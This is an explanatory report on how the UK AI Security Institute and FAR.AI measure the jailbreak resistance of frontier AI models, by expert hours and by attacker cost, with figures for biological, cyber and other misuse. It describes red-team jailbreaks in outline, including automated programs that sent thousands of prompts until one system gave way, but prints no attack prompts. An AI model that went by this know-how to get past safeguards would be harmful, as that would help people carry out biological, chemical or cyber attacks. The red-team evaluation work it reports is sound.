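The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but some systems have become harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the first took 10 minutes to jailbreak, because a publicly known method worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the experts had to develop a new method. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer.

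The improvement is uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, reports that jailbreaks took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The Institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences.

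In 2026, the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the Institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

The hours an attack takes don't determine how many requests it uses. A person who types one request a minute for seven hours sends only 420, which many rate limits would allow over a few days. Automated attacks can send far more. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a program the red team used to send thousands of questions and prompts to one AI system before the system gave way. Under a limit of 100 requests a day, an ordinary user would need 50 days to send 5,000. Testers working with a company's permission presumably don't lose their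 accounts for it, so the published times may understate how long an outsider would need.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures cost instead of time. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated cost of $14,000. That figure is a lower bound from one set of attacks, and a well-funded group could spend much more.
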